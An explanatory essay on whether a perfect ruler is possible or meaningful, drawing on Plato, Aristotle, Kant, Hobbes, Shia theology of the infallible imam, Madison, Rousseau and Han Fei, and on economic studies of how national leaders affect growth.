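# Can there be a perfect ruler, and does "perfect" mean anything in government?

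## What would a perfect ruler be?

A ruler is a person, body or machine with the final say over a whole society. A perfect ruler would always find and carry out the best way to govern, if there is one. The idea goes back to Greek political thought, and its supporters have looked for such a ruler in a god, an exceptional human being and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

The case for a perfect ruler usually starts from the failings of the imperfect ones. Plato and Kant both doubted that any human being could hold supreme power without abusing it, and from that doubt one can build a short argument:

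1. Something will settle the course that humanity takes.
2. Whatever settles it ought to be fit to do so.
3. No human being is fit to do so.
4. Therefore humanity needs a perfect ruler.

The "something" in the first premise need not be an agent. Markets, inherited customs, wars and accidents have all shaped human history without anyone choosing where it should go. The second premise is about what ought to be the case, and it could be true even if nothing fit for the task exists. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. If no human being is fit, a fit ruler would have to be something other than a single human, but that might be an assembly whose members check one another, or a machine that is merely better at the job than people are. Concluding that the ruler must be perfect requires a further, strong premise, that nothing less is fit to settle the fate of a species. Someone might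 defend this premise on the grounds that nobody could undo a mistake about humanity's whole future. But surgeons also make mistakes that nobody can undo, and few people conclude that only a perfect surgeon is fit to operate.

The main objection to the argument is that "perfect" presupposes a best way to govern. If values are plural and have no common scale, or if they are subjective, there may be no best way for a ruler to find, and a perfect ruler would be as impossible as a largest whole number.

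### Three questions in one word

That objection concerns whether a best way to govern exists. The word "perfect" conflates this question with two others: whether any agent could find the best way and carry it out, and whether that agent would have the right to rule.

The political philosopher David Estlund made similar distinctions in *Making truth safe for democracy*, where he divided the case for rule by the wise into three claims. The first is that statements about what a society ought to do are, at least often, true or false. The second is that a few people know these truths significantly better than everyone else, and the third is that their knowledge is a strong moral reason for them to hold power. According to *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) ("epistocracy" means rule by those who know), some defenders of democracy reply that political answers are a matter of "sheer personal preference",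 and others that everyone shares equally in the relevant knowledge. Estlund finds neither reply conclusive and disputes the third claim instead.

A perfect ruler has to meet a higher standard than Estlund's experts, who need only know better than other people. A perfect ruler must always know what is best and do it. Estlund points out that people who know what they ought to do may still not try to do it, because interest groups press them, because they favour themselves, or because they talk themselves into what they would otherwise recognise as wrong. He thinks good institutions and good character can often keep these pressures small. That is enough for experts, but a perfect ruler must never give in to such pressures.

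Even a ruler who knew and did what was best might have no right to rule. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that someone is entitled to be in charge because they know best. A doctor may be right about what a patient should eat, but that alone doesn't give the doctor the right to force the patient to eat it.

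A person can accept that some policies are better than others and still refuse to obey whoever knows which. Yet people sometimes deny that there are political truths because they dislike what such truths might license. Estlund finds this motive in Kenneth Arrow, a founder of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Arrow rejected the idea of an objective social good partly because he thought it meaningless to people of a certain philosophical temperament, and partly because it could justify government by an elite. Fear of an elite is a reason to ask who may rule, but it isn't evidence about whether a social good exists.

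On Estlund's reading, Socrates believed that the wise have a special claim to rule, and he stopped short of authoritarianism only because he denied that anyone was wise in the required way. His position therefore gives no grounds for opposing the rule of a divine or artificial being that is wise enough.

### What the noun does to "perfect"

In *Metaphysics*, Aristotle distinguished three senses of the Greek word *teleion*, which English translators render as "complete" or "perfect". A thing is complete when none of its parts lies outside it, as a complete stretch of time includes every moment that belongs to it. It is also complete when nothing of its kind can surpass it, so a complete doctor or flute-player lacks none of the excellence proper to that profession. Finally, a thing is complete when it has reached its end and that end is good.

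A ruler can be perfect in one of these senses but not in another. A ruler who lacks no part of the office has the last word on everything from taxes to burials but may use it atrociously, because this sense concerns only the extent of power. Being unexcelled in one's kind is closer to what people hope for. Yet Aristotle allowed that there can be a complete thief and a complete scandal-monger, so there might also be a complete tyrant, unexcelled at frightening people into obedience. The argument for a perfect ruler also requires that the ruler be skilled at the right job and get it done, which means that government must have a purpose that someone can achieve.

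The British philosopher Peter Geach argued in *Good and Evil*, a short 1956 article, that a thing can only be good as a thing of some kind, so we have to know the kind to understand the praise. He contrasted "good" with adjectives like "red". If one person can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with keener eyes can see that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. They could not pool information in this way to find out that something is a good car. "Good" behaves more like "big", whose meaning depends on the noun it describes, since a big flea is not a big animal.

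He did not think this made goodness a matter of taste. He compared "good" with "the square of". Every number has exactly one square, even though you can't get them all by multiplying by the same number. Likewise, no single description fits both good knives and good stomachs, but anyone who knows what a knife is for can work out what makes one good, whatever their own preferences.

A perfect knife is therefore easy to define, at least once someone has said which sort of knife (a perfect scalpel makes a poor bread knife). A perfect ruler is harder to define. In another of Geach's examples, someone who does not know what a hygrometer is for does not really know what "good hygrometer" means, but can find out by learning that hygrometers measure humidity. This remedy fails with rulers because people who know perfectly well what governments do still disagree about what governments are for: keeping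 the peace, protecting liberty, making people prosperous, making them virtuous, or some mixture of these. Agreeing on the list would not end the dispute. The economist Amartya Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, observes that two people can both care about economic equity and personal liberty and yet weigh them differently where the two conflict. Such people would have different ideas of a good ruler, even though each idea was clear enough.

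Geach's thesis about grammar is open to challenge. A nuclear missile can be an excellent missile and still be a bad thing, and here "bad" does not seem to take its standard from "missile". If some things are good or bad outright, a defender of the perfect ruler could say that such a ruler brings about the best state of the world, without first settling what government is for. Geach would have objected that words like "event" are too empty to carry any standard. He wrote that Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism, but that it is senseless to ask whether it was a good or bad event. Even if he was wrong about this, the defender would still have to settle which states of the world are best, which is hardly easier than settling what government is for.

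Geach was also suspicious of the move from "good" to "best". English speakers talk about *a* good chess move but *the* right move, and he thought that applying this way of thinking to right action had led people to believe God would be obliged to create the best of all possible worlds. He replied that we should expect from a good Creator "a good world, not the right world". If God need only create a good world, a government presumably need only be good too, and a ruler might be thoroughly good without being perfect in the sense the argument requires.

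### Optimal, maximal and dominated

Whether there is a best way to govern depends on how the available ways compare. A ranking is complete when, for any two options, one is at least as good as the other. Within a ranking, complete or not, several terms need keeping apart:

- An option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other option.
- It is *maximal* if it is not worse than any other option.
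- It is *dominated* if it is worse than some other option on at least one value and better on none.
- Two options are *incomparable* if neither is better and they are not equally good.

Suppose that a tenant has to choose between three flats and cares only about rent and the journey to work.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Journey to work |
|---|---|---|
| A | £900 | 50 minutes |
| B | £1,300 | 15 minutes |
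| C | £1,400 | 55 minutes |

A and B both dominate C, which costs more and is further away. To rank A and B, the tenant needs a rate for trading money against time. If each minute of the journey counts as £10 a month, A costs the equivalent of £1,400 and B £1,450, so A is optimal. At £15 a minute the totals are £1,650 and £1,525, so B is optimal. At about £11.43 they are equally good, so both are optimal. But the tenant may have no such rate, and after careful thought may still find no reason to put either flat first or to call them equal. Then A and B are both maximal and neither is optimal. The tenant can still choose sensibly by taking either of them rather than C.

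Sen argues that ethical and political reasoning can properly end in this position. Every optimal option is maximal, but the reverse holds only under special conditions, such as a consistent ranking that compares every pair of options. Even such a ranking may have no best option. If there are infinitely many options, each may have a better one, and then none is even maximal.

Sen adds that a ranking can have gaps even when every comparison has a definite answer. "A is at least as good as B" and "B is at least as good as A" may both be false, which leaves no best option. So the political truths on which Estlund's experts rely would be enough for a perfect ruler only if they also identified a best way to govern.

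A best option may also exist without anyone being able to identify it. Sen reads the story of Buridan's ass, the donkey that starved between two haystacks, in this way. One stack was very likely larger, but the donkey could not tell which and should have eaten from either. A ruler who cannot identify the best option likewise lacks knowledge, and would repeat the donkey's mistake by delaying every decision until the best option became clear.

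Even the verdict against dominated options is open to some dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) reports an argument by the philosopher Ruth Chang that the balance between values matters as well as their amounts. Adding only pleasure to a life might make it no better, because the pleasure would then be out of proportion. If she is right, a dominated option is not always worse overall, though flat C seems unlikely to be such an exception.

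### Plural, subjective, relative, unknown

People who doubt that there is a best way to govern often say together that values are plural, subjective, relative and unknown, but these are four separate claims. Suppose a ruler must decide whether to build a road through an old wood.

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, which can't be reduced to a single one. For a pluralist, the hours that drivers would save and the beauty of the wood may be different goods, rather than amounts of a single thing such as happiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pluralism is independent of any theory about what makes moral claims true, so both goods may be objective. Isaiah Berlin, the best-known pluralist, thought that such values were objective. Not all pluralists believe that pluralism implies that some options can't be compared; the philosopher James Griffin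 denied it.

Subjectivism is the view that what is good depends on the attitudes of some person or group. On this view, the wood has value because people care about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* uses the analogy of a diamond, which is made of carbon whatever anyone thinks, but is worth $1,000 only as long as people take it to be worth that. The entry calls this view "non-objectivism", because many philosophers keep "subjectivism" for the narrower thesis that moral judgements report the speaker's own attitudes. Moral realism is the opposing view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Some philosophers use "realism" more loosely. The encyclopedia's *Moral Realism* (2005) says that realists agree only that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true, which a subjectivist could accept.

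If values are relative, the truth of a moral claim varies with the person or group. For example, one town ought to keep its woodland while another ought to cut down an identical one. Whether values are relative is a separate question from whether they are subjective, meaning dependent on minds. Joyce (2007), in *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism*, calls the two issues "orthogonal". Someone might believe that different castes have different duties as a fact about the universe, which would make duties relative and objective. Or goodness might be whatever an ideally informed and impartial observer would approve of, which would make it dependent on a mind but the same for everyone.

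Finally, there may be a right answer about the road that nobody knows. Subjectivism does not imply this, since people can know what a diamond is worth. Ignorance fits realism better, because everyone can be wrong about facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. Disagreement about the road would not show which of these claims is true, since people disagree in almost every field, including those where nobody doubts that there are facts.

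A perfect ruler would help most where the problem is ignorance. If an answer exists that human beings cannot find, a wiser ruler might find it. But wisdom would not create a scale for weighing the road against the wood if none exists. And if the wood matters only because people care about it, the ruler would first have to decide whose concern counts.

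## Why have people argued that no human is fit to rule?

Plato gave two different answers to the question of who should rule. In the *Republic*, Socrates says that cities will have no rest from evils until philosophers become kings or kings become philosophers. Plato knew that power would tempt such people, so he allowed his rulers no private property or families, and made them study and serve in lesser posts until they were about fifty. He thought that with these precautions a few human beings could be fit to rule.

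Plato was less hopeful in the *Laws* than in the *Republic*, which had promised people rest from their troubles if philosophers ruled. Aristotle reported that the *Laws* was the later work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Laws*. In R. G. Bury's 1926 translation, the main speaker, an unnamed Athenian, tells a story about the age when the god Cronus governed the world. Cronus knew that no human being could control all human affairs, answering to nobody, without becoming proud and unjust. So he set spirits over the cities, much as people herd goats themselves instead of putting a goat in charge, and the spirits gave humanity peace and justice. The Athenian concludes that people have no rest from their troubles wherever a mortal rules instead of a god.

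The age of Cronus is over, but the Athenian thinks people should imitate it by obeying reason, the immortal part of themselves, and calling whatever reason arranges "law". Officials then become servants of the law, and the highest office goes to the person who obeys it best. Plato's version of the argument therefore starts from the same premise as the argument for a perfect ruler but ends with the rule of law.

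Plato did not give up the ideal of the wise ruler altogether. The Athenian also says that the best state arises only when one person combines the greatest power with wisdom and temperance. Later he adds that anyone with a divine gift for grasping the truth would need no laws, because no law ranks above knowledge. But he thinks there is no such mind anywhere, or hardly any, so people must settle for law as second best. Plato therefore faces the difficulty Estlund found in Socrates. If someone with such a mind ever appeared, Plato would have little reason to keep that person under the law.

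### Corruption, ignorance and partiality

In Book 9 of the *Laws* the Athenian gives two reasons why people need laws. Nobody's nature equips them to know what is best for a society, and those who do know are not always able and willing to do it. Even if someone understands that politics concerns the common good, human nature will pull them towards greed and selfishness once they have absolute power and answer to nobody. Other writers add partiality to these charges of ignorance and corruption. Partiality resembles corruption, but even an honest person with no power can be partial.

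Plato compares giving one soul too much power with putting too much sail on a ship or too much food into a body. He writes that no mortal soul that is young and answers to nobody can hold the highest office on earth without filling with folly. He limits the claim to the young here, but the story of Cronus applies to everyone. His main example is the Persian royal family. Cyrus was away at war while his sons were growing up, and the women and eunuchs of the court let nobody oppose the boys and made everyone praise whatever they did. Once in power, one of the sons, Cambyses, killed his brother, took to drink and lost the throne. Darius, who had not grown up in a palace, restored the kingdom but raised his own son Xerxes in one, with much the same result.

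The princes in these stories go bad because nobody ever contradicts them. If power corrupts in this way, a ruler who hears contradiction might be safe, and Plato says that Persia prospered under Cyrus because the king allowed free speech and took good advice. Corruption would then be a danger of certain courts and upbringings more than a fixed part of human nature. A few royal biographies were too little evidence to settle the question, and systematic data on rulers came much later.

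Partiality is harder to remove by education. In Book III of the *Politics*, Aristotle observes that doctors who fall ill call in other doctors, because people judge badly in their own case. A king is always in a similar position, since almost any decision about taxes, war or the succession affects him or his family. In the same chapter, Aristotle describes law as reason without desire. On this view, putting a human being in charge adds a wild animal, because desire and anger warp the judgement of even the best people. He attributes these arguments to opponents of absolute kingship and does not think them decisive in every case. Elsewhere in Book III, he allows that someone as far above the other citizens in virtue as a god among human beings ought to be king, and that legislating for such a person would be absurd.

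Aristotle also saw a difficulty in preferring law to rulers. People write the laws, and a law can favour the rich or the poor just as an official can. Plato deals with this by denying that enactments made in the interest of one section of the city are true laws. This makes law impartial by definition, but citizens still have to work out which enactments count as law, and their own desires influence that judgment too.

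The philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau described a lawgiver who would escape all three charges, and concluded that "it would take gods to give men laws." In *The Legislator*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), he says that discovering the best rules for a nation would take a superior intelligence that saw all human passions but felt none of them. It would know human nature thoroughly without sharing it. Its happiness would not depend on ours, yet it would be willing to concern itself with ours, and it would have the patience to work in one century for a reward in the next.

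Rousseau was right to list these qualities separately, because a being could have some without the others. Shepherds know far more than their sheep and have no stake in quarrels within the flock, but they also shear the sheep and sell them for meat. Thrasymachus, who argues against Socrates in the *Republic*, uses this example to claim that rulers look after their subjects only for their own benefit. When Plato compares the spirits to herdsmen, he has to add that Cronus appointed them out of love for humanity, because their superior nature alone would not have made them good rulers.

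### The master who needs a master

If corruption is the problem, an obvious remedy is to put somebody in a position to restrain the ruler. Kant, in *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), explained why this remedy seems never to be complete. His reasoning has four steps:

1. A human being who lives among others will abuse his freedom if he has nobody above him.
2. So every human being needs a master, who can force him to obey laws that apply to all.
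3. The only place to find a master is the human race.
4. So the master also needs a master.

Kant adds that a group of elected people would be no better than a single person, since each would abuse his freedom if nobody above him could enforce the law. The highest master would have to be just in himself "and yet a man". Kant calls this the hardest of all human problems and says a complete solution is impossible, because nobody can build anything perfectly straight from wood as crooked as humanity.

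Taken strictly, Kant's argument leads to a circle rather than an infinite regress, because there are only finitely many people. If everyone has a master and every master is a person, anyone who follows the chain upwards must eventually come back to somebody they have already passed. Suppose Anna answers to Boris, Boris to Chen, and Chen to Anna. Each has a master and nobody is at the top. Kant sees no way out because he thinks of a master as someone *above*, and Anna can't be both above Chen and below him.

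In practice, people can sometimes be each other's masters in different respects. A president may command the army and nominate judges, while the judges can send her to prison and the voters can remove her. This arrangement does not require anyone to be incorruptible, though it can fail, for instance if the president and the judges collude or the army ignores the court.

Thomas Hobbes had considered such arrangements in *Leviathan* (1651) and rejected them with a similar regress. He argued that anyone who sets the laws above the ruler also sets a judge above him, with the power to punish him. That judge is then the real ruler and would need another judge, and so on without end. Hobbes inferred that people should stop at the first step and leave one human ruler answerable to nobody on earth. Kant rejected this because he thought such a ruler would certainly abuse the position.

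Theologians of Twelver Shiism, the largest branch of Shia Islam, stopped the regress at a different point. Twelvers believe that God appointed twelve successive imams to lead the community after the Prophet Muhammad. In the thirteenth century, the astronomer and theologian Nasir al-Din al-Tusi argued that an imam must be infallible. His student al-Hilli set out the reasoning in a commentary finished in 1297, part of which Karim Aghili has translated as *Allamah al-Hilli on Imamate in his Kashf al-Murad, Part 1*. According to this argument, people need an imam because they are liable to err. An imam who was also liable to err would need another imam for the same reason. The series can end only with someone free from error, who is the true imam.

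Under this argument, a ruler must meet a higher standard than under Kant's. Kant's master has to be just, but an imam also guides people, so even an honest mistake would disqualify him. According to WikiShia, an online encyclopedia of Shia Islam, Twelver scholars hold that the imams are immune throughout their lives from mistakes and from sins, including unintentional ones. That immunity would answer the charges of both ignorance and corruption. Al-Tusi nonetheless thought that an imam could sin but never did, because an imam who was unable to sin would deserve no praise for his obedience.

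Al-Hilli gives further arguments for the same conclusion. One is that the Qur'an commands believers to obey those in authority, so if an imam did wrong, they would have to condemn what God had told them to follow. Another is that somebody must preserve the divine law, because nothing else can. Scripture and the Prophet's example do not contain every detailed ruling. He says the community's agreement is no substitute, because each member can err and therefore all of them can.

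A group of fallible people is still fallible, but it may be much less fallible than its members. If three judges each decide correctly four times out of five, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about nine times out of ten. Al-Hilli would presumably say that nine out of ten isn't good enough. He argues that if an imam could err, believers could not trust the religious practices they received from him, which would defeat the purpose of religious duties. His case for an infallible guide therefore depends on a need for certainty, which comes from his view of the purpose of divine law. Someone who wants a ruler to set taxes and defend the borders doesn't need that certainty.

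Sunni theologians did not accept that the Prophet's successors had to be infallible. *Defending The Arguments for the Necessity of Infallibility of Imam* (2017), which argues the Shia side, reports that Fakhr al-Din al-Razi required only that they be just. On this view, a just leader who sometimes makes mistakes would be fit to rule, even though others would occasionally have to correct him.

An infallible ruler would also be hard to find. Al-Hilli calls infallibility an inner faculty that only God can recognise, and infers that only God can appoint an imam. Even an appointed imam may not govern. Twelvers believe that the twelfth imam has been in hiding since the ninth century, and al-Tusi blames his absence on human beings. Al-Hilli replies to critics that the imam is a blessing even when he exercises no authority, since he still preserves the divine law and his existence restrains believers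 from wrongdoing. But the people who decide cases and collect taxes in his absence are fallible, and this leaves open who restrains them.

Kant had his own reason for not ending the regress with a superhuman master. Earlier in the essay he claims that nature meant human beings to enjoy only the happiness they create through their own reason, and that humanity must achieve a just constitution for itself. A god who imposed a just constitution would deprive humanity of that achievement. Readers who don't share Kant's belief that nature has purposes may care less about this.

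A few paragraphs before the crooked wood, Kant uses another image of trees that suggests how people might do better without a perfect master. Trees in a forest grow tall and straight because each has to reach past its neighbours for light, while a tree that stands alone, like an absolute ruler, puts out branches at random and grows crooked.

### Making do with ordinary people

Plato had already recommended dividing a ruler's power. He thought that the kings of Argos and Messene ruined themselves because their lawgivers had relied on oaths to restrain them, while Sparta survived because it had split up the royal power. Sparta had two kings at once. A council of twenty-eight elders had an equal say with them in the most important matters, and a board of officials called ephors, chosen almost by lot, provided a further check. The finished constitution did not require any ruler to be a god, although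 the Athenian in Plato's dialogue credits a god with the dual kingship.

James Madison defended the proposed US Constitution on similar grounds in *Federalist* 51 (1788). If people were angels, he wrote, they would need no government, and if angels governed them, the government would need no controls. Since neither is true, a constitution must first enable the government to control the governed and then oblige it to control itself. Elections are the main way to do this. As a further precaution, Madison wanted to give the members of each branch the means and the personal motive to resist the others, so that their rival ambitions would make up for a shortage of virtue.

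Madison also considered protecting minorities by setting up a power independent of the whole society, such as a hereditary king, but he thought this a precarious safeguard. Such a power might still side with the majority against the minority, or turn against both. His objection applies directly to the hope that a ruler will be impartial simply because it stands outside society. Independence from every faction removes one source of partiality, but it also leaves the factions without a means of resisting the ruler.

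Rousseau's compromise was to separate wisdom from power. His lawgiver proposes laws but holds no office and cannot enact them. *The Legislator* cites Lycurgus, who gave up the throne of Sparta before giving the city its laws, and the Greek cities that invited foreigners to write theirs. Rousseau believed Rome came close to destruction when it put lawmaking power and supreme command in the same hands. Even a lawgiver of godlike intelligence would have to submit proposals to a free vote, because nobody can be sure that one person's will agrees with the general will until the people have voted.

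Rousseau sees that people would need to be public-spirited to appreciate a lawgiver's good laws, but that only good laws could make them so. Since the lawgiver can neither force people to accept the laws nor persuade them by argument, he has to claim that the laws come from the gods. Rousseau admires the great lawgivers who did this and thinks only real wisdom could make their laws last. But it is doubtful whether people who vote for a law because they believe a god wrote it have consented to it freely. If the deception works, the lawgiver may get his way as surely as a king would, even though he has no official power.

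The Chinese philosopher Han Fei, who died in 233 BCE, objected on more practical grounds that exceptional people are too rare to rely on. In chapter 40 of the *Han Feizi*, his collected writings, he responds to the complaint that giving power to a bad ruler is like giving wings to a tiger. He says that sages and monsters each come along about once in a thousand generations, and that most rulers fall in between. *A mediocre ruler must rule* (2025), an article on his political theory, starts from the same observation. Han Fei argues that a state that keeps to its laws will be in good order under these middling rulers and fall into disorder only when a monster arrives. If the state abandons them and waits for a sage, it will have a thousand generations of disorder for one of order.

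In Han Fei's comparisons, a drowning man in the middle of China can't wait for a famous swimmer to arrive from the far south-east coast, and a traveller doesn't need the greatest charioteer in history. An average driver can cover a thousand *li* in a day if fresh horses and a sound carriage are stationed every fifty *li* (about twenty kilometres).

This was not an argument for limiting the monarchy. Pines (2013), in *Submerged by Absolute Power*, knows of no other text as preoccupied with preserving the ruler's authority as the *Han Feizi*. Han Fei even condemned the legendary king Yao for giving up his throne to a worthier man. If the worthiest person ought to rule, any ambitious minister can claim to be worthier than the king, and some will use that claim to justify murdering him. A general belief that only a perfect ruler is fit to govern would create the same danger, because everyone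 who claimed to be perfect, or to speak for someone who was, would have a reason to overthrow any existing government.

In Pines's reading, Han Fei saw the ruler's own inadequacy as the main internal threat to his authority, and responded by reducing the ruler's personal part in policy almost to nothing. Even the "sage" in Han Fei's writings is usually only an adequate king who relies on impartial laws and employs good ministers. But Pines points out that if the king hardly intervenes, real authority passes to the people around him, the same people Han Fei had warned kings against. Kant's problem then recurs, because the ministers who hold authority also need a master.

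### From "unfit" to "perfect"

Plato, Kant and Madison all held that human beings are unfit to hold unchecked supreme power, but none concluded that we need a perfect ruler. Al-Tusi looked for someone able to fill the office as it was, whereas Madison changed the office because he expected ordinary people to fill it.

Different bodies can have the final say on different matters: a court on what the constitution means, a parliament on taxes, and the voters on who sits in parliament. This is one reply to a supporter of the perfect ruler, who might insist, with Hobbes, that the office can't change because somebody must always have the final say. The separate bodies may reach a deadlock, and Hobbes, who wrote after a civil war between a king and a parliament, had reason to fear that. Whether deadlock is worse than the abuses of a ruler whom nobody can resist will depend on the country and the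 time.

Even if one ruler must have the final say, the case for a perfect ruler still depends on the premise that an imperfect one would not be good enough. The best argument for that premise is that small risks add up. Suppose a ruler has to make 1,000 decisions about humanity's future, any mistake would be fatal, and the ruler has a 99.9% chance of getting each one right, independently of the others. The chance of getting them all right is only about 37%. At 99% per decision, it would be less than one in 20,000. Someone who expects many such decisions has good reason to want a ruler far more reliable than any human.

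Another way to reduce the danger is to have the ruler make fewer irreversible decisions. With ten instead of 1,000, the ruler who is right 99.9% of the time has a 99% chance of avoiding disaster. A society could aim for this by delaying such decisions, dividing them up or making them reversible where it can. Han Fei's willingness to put up with one monster in a thousand generations is likewise reasonable only if people can recover afterwards.

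Checks and balances help less with ignorance than with corruption and partiality. Political rivals have good reason to expose each other's thefts and favouritism, but rivalry won't give them knowledge that none of them has, such as how to prevent a plague. A wiser being would have most to offer here, but it could advise without ruling, just as Rousseau's lawgiver drafts laws without the power to enact them. To show that it should rule, its supporters would have to argue both that people would reject or misuse its advice and that it could be trusted with the power to overrule them. If people built such a being, Kant's regress would begin again with its builders.

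## Does the record of human rulers bear this out?

Economists now have records of more than a thousand national leaders, whereas Plato had only a few royal families as evidence. They have mostly studied how these leaders affected economic growth, which is easier to compare across countries than justice or wisdom. Their samples include elected presidents and prime ministers who share final authority with others, so "ruler" in this section means whoever leads a national government.

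Economic growth under a ruler may not be the ruler's doing. Coups are less common when the economy is doing well, so a boom can keep a ruler in office even if the ruler did nothing to cause it.

### When a ruler dies in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying rulers who died in office from natural causes or accidents, which usually have nothing to do with the economy. They excluded assassinations because assassins may be reacting to a crisis. Among 1,108 rulers in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 57 suitable deaths with enough data to compare average growth in the five years before with the five years after.

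They then tested whether growth changed more across these deaths than it usually did in the same countries at other times. It did, which implies that rulers differ widely in their effect on growth. A ruler one standard deviation better than average, or better than about five in six, would add roughly 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, making the economy about 16% larger after a decade than under an average ruler. The evidence is fairly strong but not overwhelming. Chance alone would produce changes this large about 6% of the time on one of their tests and 2% on the other. When they pretended that each death had happened five or six years earlier, they found no unusual change, as expected if the deaths were responsible.

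On average, growth changed by almost exactly zero after a ruler died, so the rulers who died were on the whole no worse than their successors. In China, growth rose from 1.7% a year under Mao to 5.9% after his death, but elsewhere it fell.

Jones and Olken also compared 29 autocrats with 22 democratic rulers. A difference of one standard deviation in leader quality changed annual growth by about 2.1 percentage points under the autocrats, but they could detect no effect under the democrats. The effect was clearest for autocrats who ruled without any political parties, though only nine of the deaths were of such rulers. They suggest that democratic institutions might have prevented Samora Machel's disastrous policies in Mozambique, but might also have held back Lee Kuan Yew's successful ones in Singapore.

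None of this shows that autocrats are worse rulers than democrats. Jones and Olken (2004) wrote in the abstract of an earlier draft that growth seemed to improve after autocrats died. In the 2005 version, growth rose by 0.4 points after autocrats died and fell by 0.5 points after democrats died, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their results suggest that who rules matters more when nobody can restrain the ruler, whether the ruler is good or bad.

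### How many autocrats are good for growth?

Han Fei thought sages and monsters were equally rare. Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, tested something close to this with data from 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. For each of 661 autocrats, they checked whether growth during the reign was significantly above or below the average for all countries and years. If autocrats made no difference, about 2.5% of them would fall into each group by chance.

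Rizio and Skali found that 3.3% of autocrats, about 22 people, were "growth-positive", which is not significantly more than chance would predict. Another 6.8%, about 45 people, were "growth-negative". They also found that 1.5% of autocrats had significantly fewer recessions than expected, while 13.9% had significantly more. They concluded that belief in benevolent autocrats is "fundamentally misguided".

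This conclusion is stronger than Rizio and Skali's evidence. They call their main method "naive" because it attributes all the growth during a reign to the ruler, and they chose it partly because it should make rulers look more important than they are. But it can also make autocrats look worse than they are. If autocrats had no effect on growth but tended to rule countries whose geography or history slowed growth, more of their reigns would still fall into the bad group and fewer into the good one. Growth under autocrats was about 0.8 points a year lower on average. The pattern held when Rizio and Skali allowed for colonial history, commodity prices and several other influences, but their main comparisons do not subtract each country's own average growth.

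They also compared growth just before and just after these unusual autocrats took office. Growth fell by between 6.5 and 9.6 points when the growth-negative ones arrived. They found no significant change for the growth-positive ones, and inferred that these rulers were mostly "riding the wave" of earlier success. But their estimates for this group were all positive, between 2.8 and 6.1 points a year, and too imprecise to rule out zero. An increase of three points a year would be enormous if real. They had also picked the growth-negative rulers because growth was poor during their reigns, so a fall after they arrived is not very surprising.

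Even a well-established list of autocrats who raised growth could include some who were not benevolent. Rizio and Skali point out that an autocrat has a selfish reason to make the economy grow if he owns much of it, or if the group that backed his rise to power can still remove him. They therefore treat their count of growth-positive autocrats as an upper limit on the number of benevolent ones.

### Telling good rulers from lucky ones

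Some rulers really are better for growth than others, if Jones and Olken are right. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to find out which ones. They borrowed a method that researchers use to judge schoolteachers by their pupils' test scores, where a good year may reflect the teacher, the school or luck. It has three main steps:

1. Subtract the growth of the surrounding region in the same year, so that a ruler gets no credit for a worldwide boom.
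2. Compare what remains with growth under the same country's other rulers.
3. Shrink the result towards zero, by more if the reign was short or the country's growth is erratic.

Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana, ranked first in Easterly and Pennings's list of leaders by estimated contribution to economic growth. Income per head grew by about 9.6% a year while he was in office, and they credit him with 3.25 percentage points of that. Lee Kuan Yew ranked eleventh. Raoul Cédras, a general, was at the bottom. His coup in Haiti led other countries to impose crippling trade sanctions.

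Such clear cases were rare. Of 646 rulers who held office for at least three years, 602 had effects that Easterly and Pennings could not distinguish from zero. One was Deng Xiaoping, whom people often credit with China's boom, because China's growth has been erratic and was also fast under most of its other rulers. Another was Goukouni Oueddei of Chad, where the economy shrank by an average of 16% a year for three years. Chad's growth swings so widely that this might have been bad luck.

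Easterly and Pennings also ran simulations in which they knew each ruler's true effect on growth, to test how well different methods could estimate it. Estimates based on average growth during the reign were typically off by 3.2 points. Assuming that every ruler was equally good gave a typical error of only 1.5 points. On this evidence, people who praise or blame a ruler for the growth figures would judge more accurately if they ignored them. Even the best method reduced the typical error only to about 1.3 points.

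Rizio and Skali judge autocrats by average growth during their reigns, which is a serious problem because growth also depends on a country's circumstances. When Easterly and Pennings compared rulers with others from the same country and region, the surplus of bad autocrats disappeared. Outside established democracies, they found 15 rulers who were significantly good for growth and 13 who were significantly bad. But this comparison can hide bad government. If a country has one terrible autocrat after another, it treats slow growth as a feature of the country, and none of them looks unusual. Rizio and Skali's method would rate all of them as bad. Neither study can separate a country's misfortunes from a long run of bad rulers.

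Easterly and Pennings also found a smaller contrast between regimes than Jones and Olken did. They estimated that one standard deviation of ruler quality corresponded to 1.35 points of growth in autocracies and countries in transition, and 1.04 in established democracies. They could not rule out that the true figures were equal. Elected rulers therefore probably matter for growth, even though Jones and Olken could not detect an effect from 22 deaths.

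These results are discouraging for anyone hoping to find a good autocrat. Easterly and Pennings had each ruler's complete growth record and still left more than nine in ten unclassified. A country choosing a ruler has no such record. It may know other things, such as what the candidate plans to do, and a catastrophe like Mao's famine is obvious without a statistical test. But people also tend to attribute results to rulers who didn't cause them. Rizio and Skali cite experiments in which people credited group results to leaders who had no control over them.

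### Do checks on rulers help?

Researchers can study whether restraints on rulers help on average without knowing which rulers are good. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) compared countries that became democracies with countries that did not, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for the path of national income before the change. They estimated that becoming a democracy raises income per head by about 20% in the long run. The gain takes 25 years, according to Democracy Digest's *Democracy fosters economic growth*. That works out at about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. Acemoglu's team got similar results when they used waves of democratisation in neighbouring countries to predict which countries would change. The gains seemed to come from more investment, more schooling and better health.

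The size of the gain is uncertain. In a comment also titled *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Eberhardt showed that the result was sensitive to dropping a few observations. When he allowed the effect of democracy to vary between countries, he still found a lasting benefit, but only about half as large.

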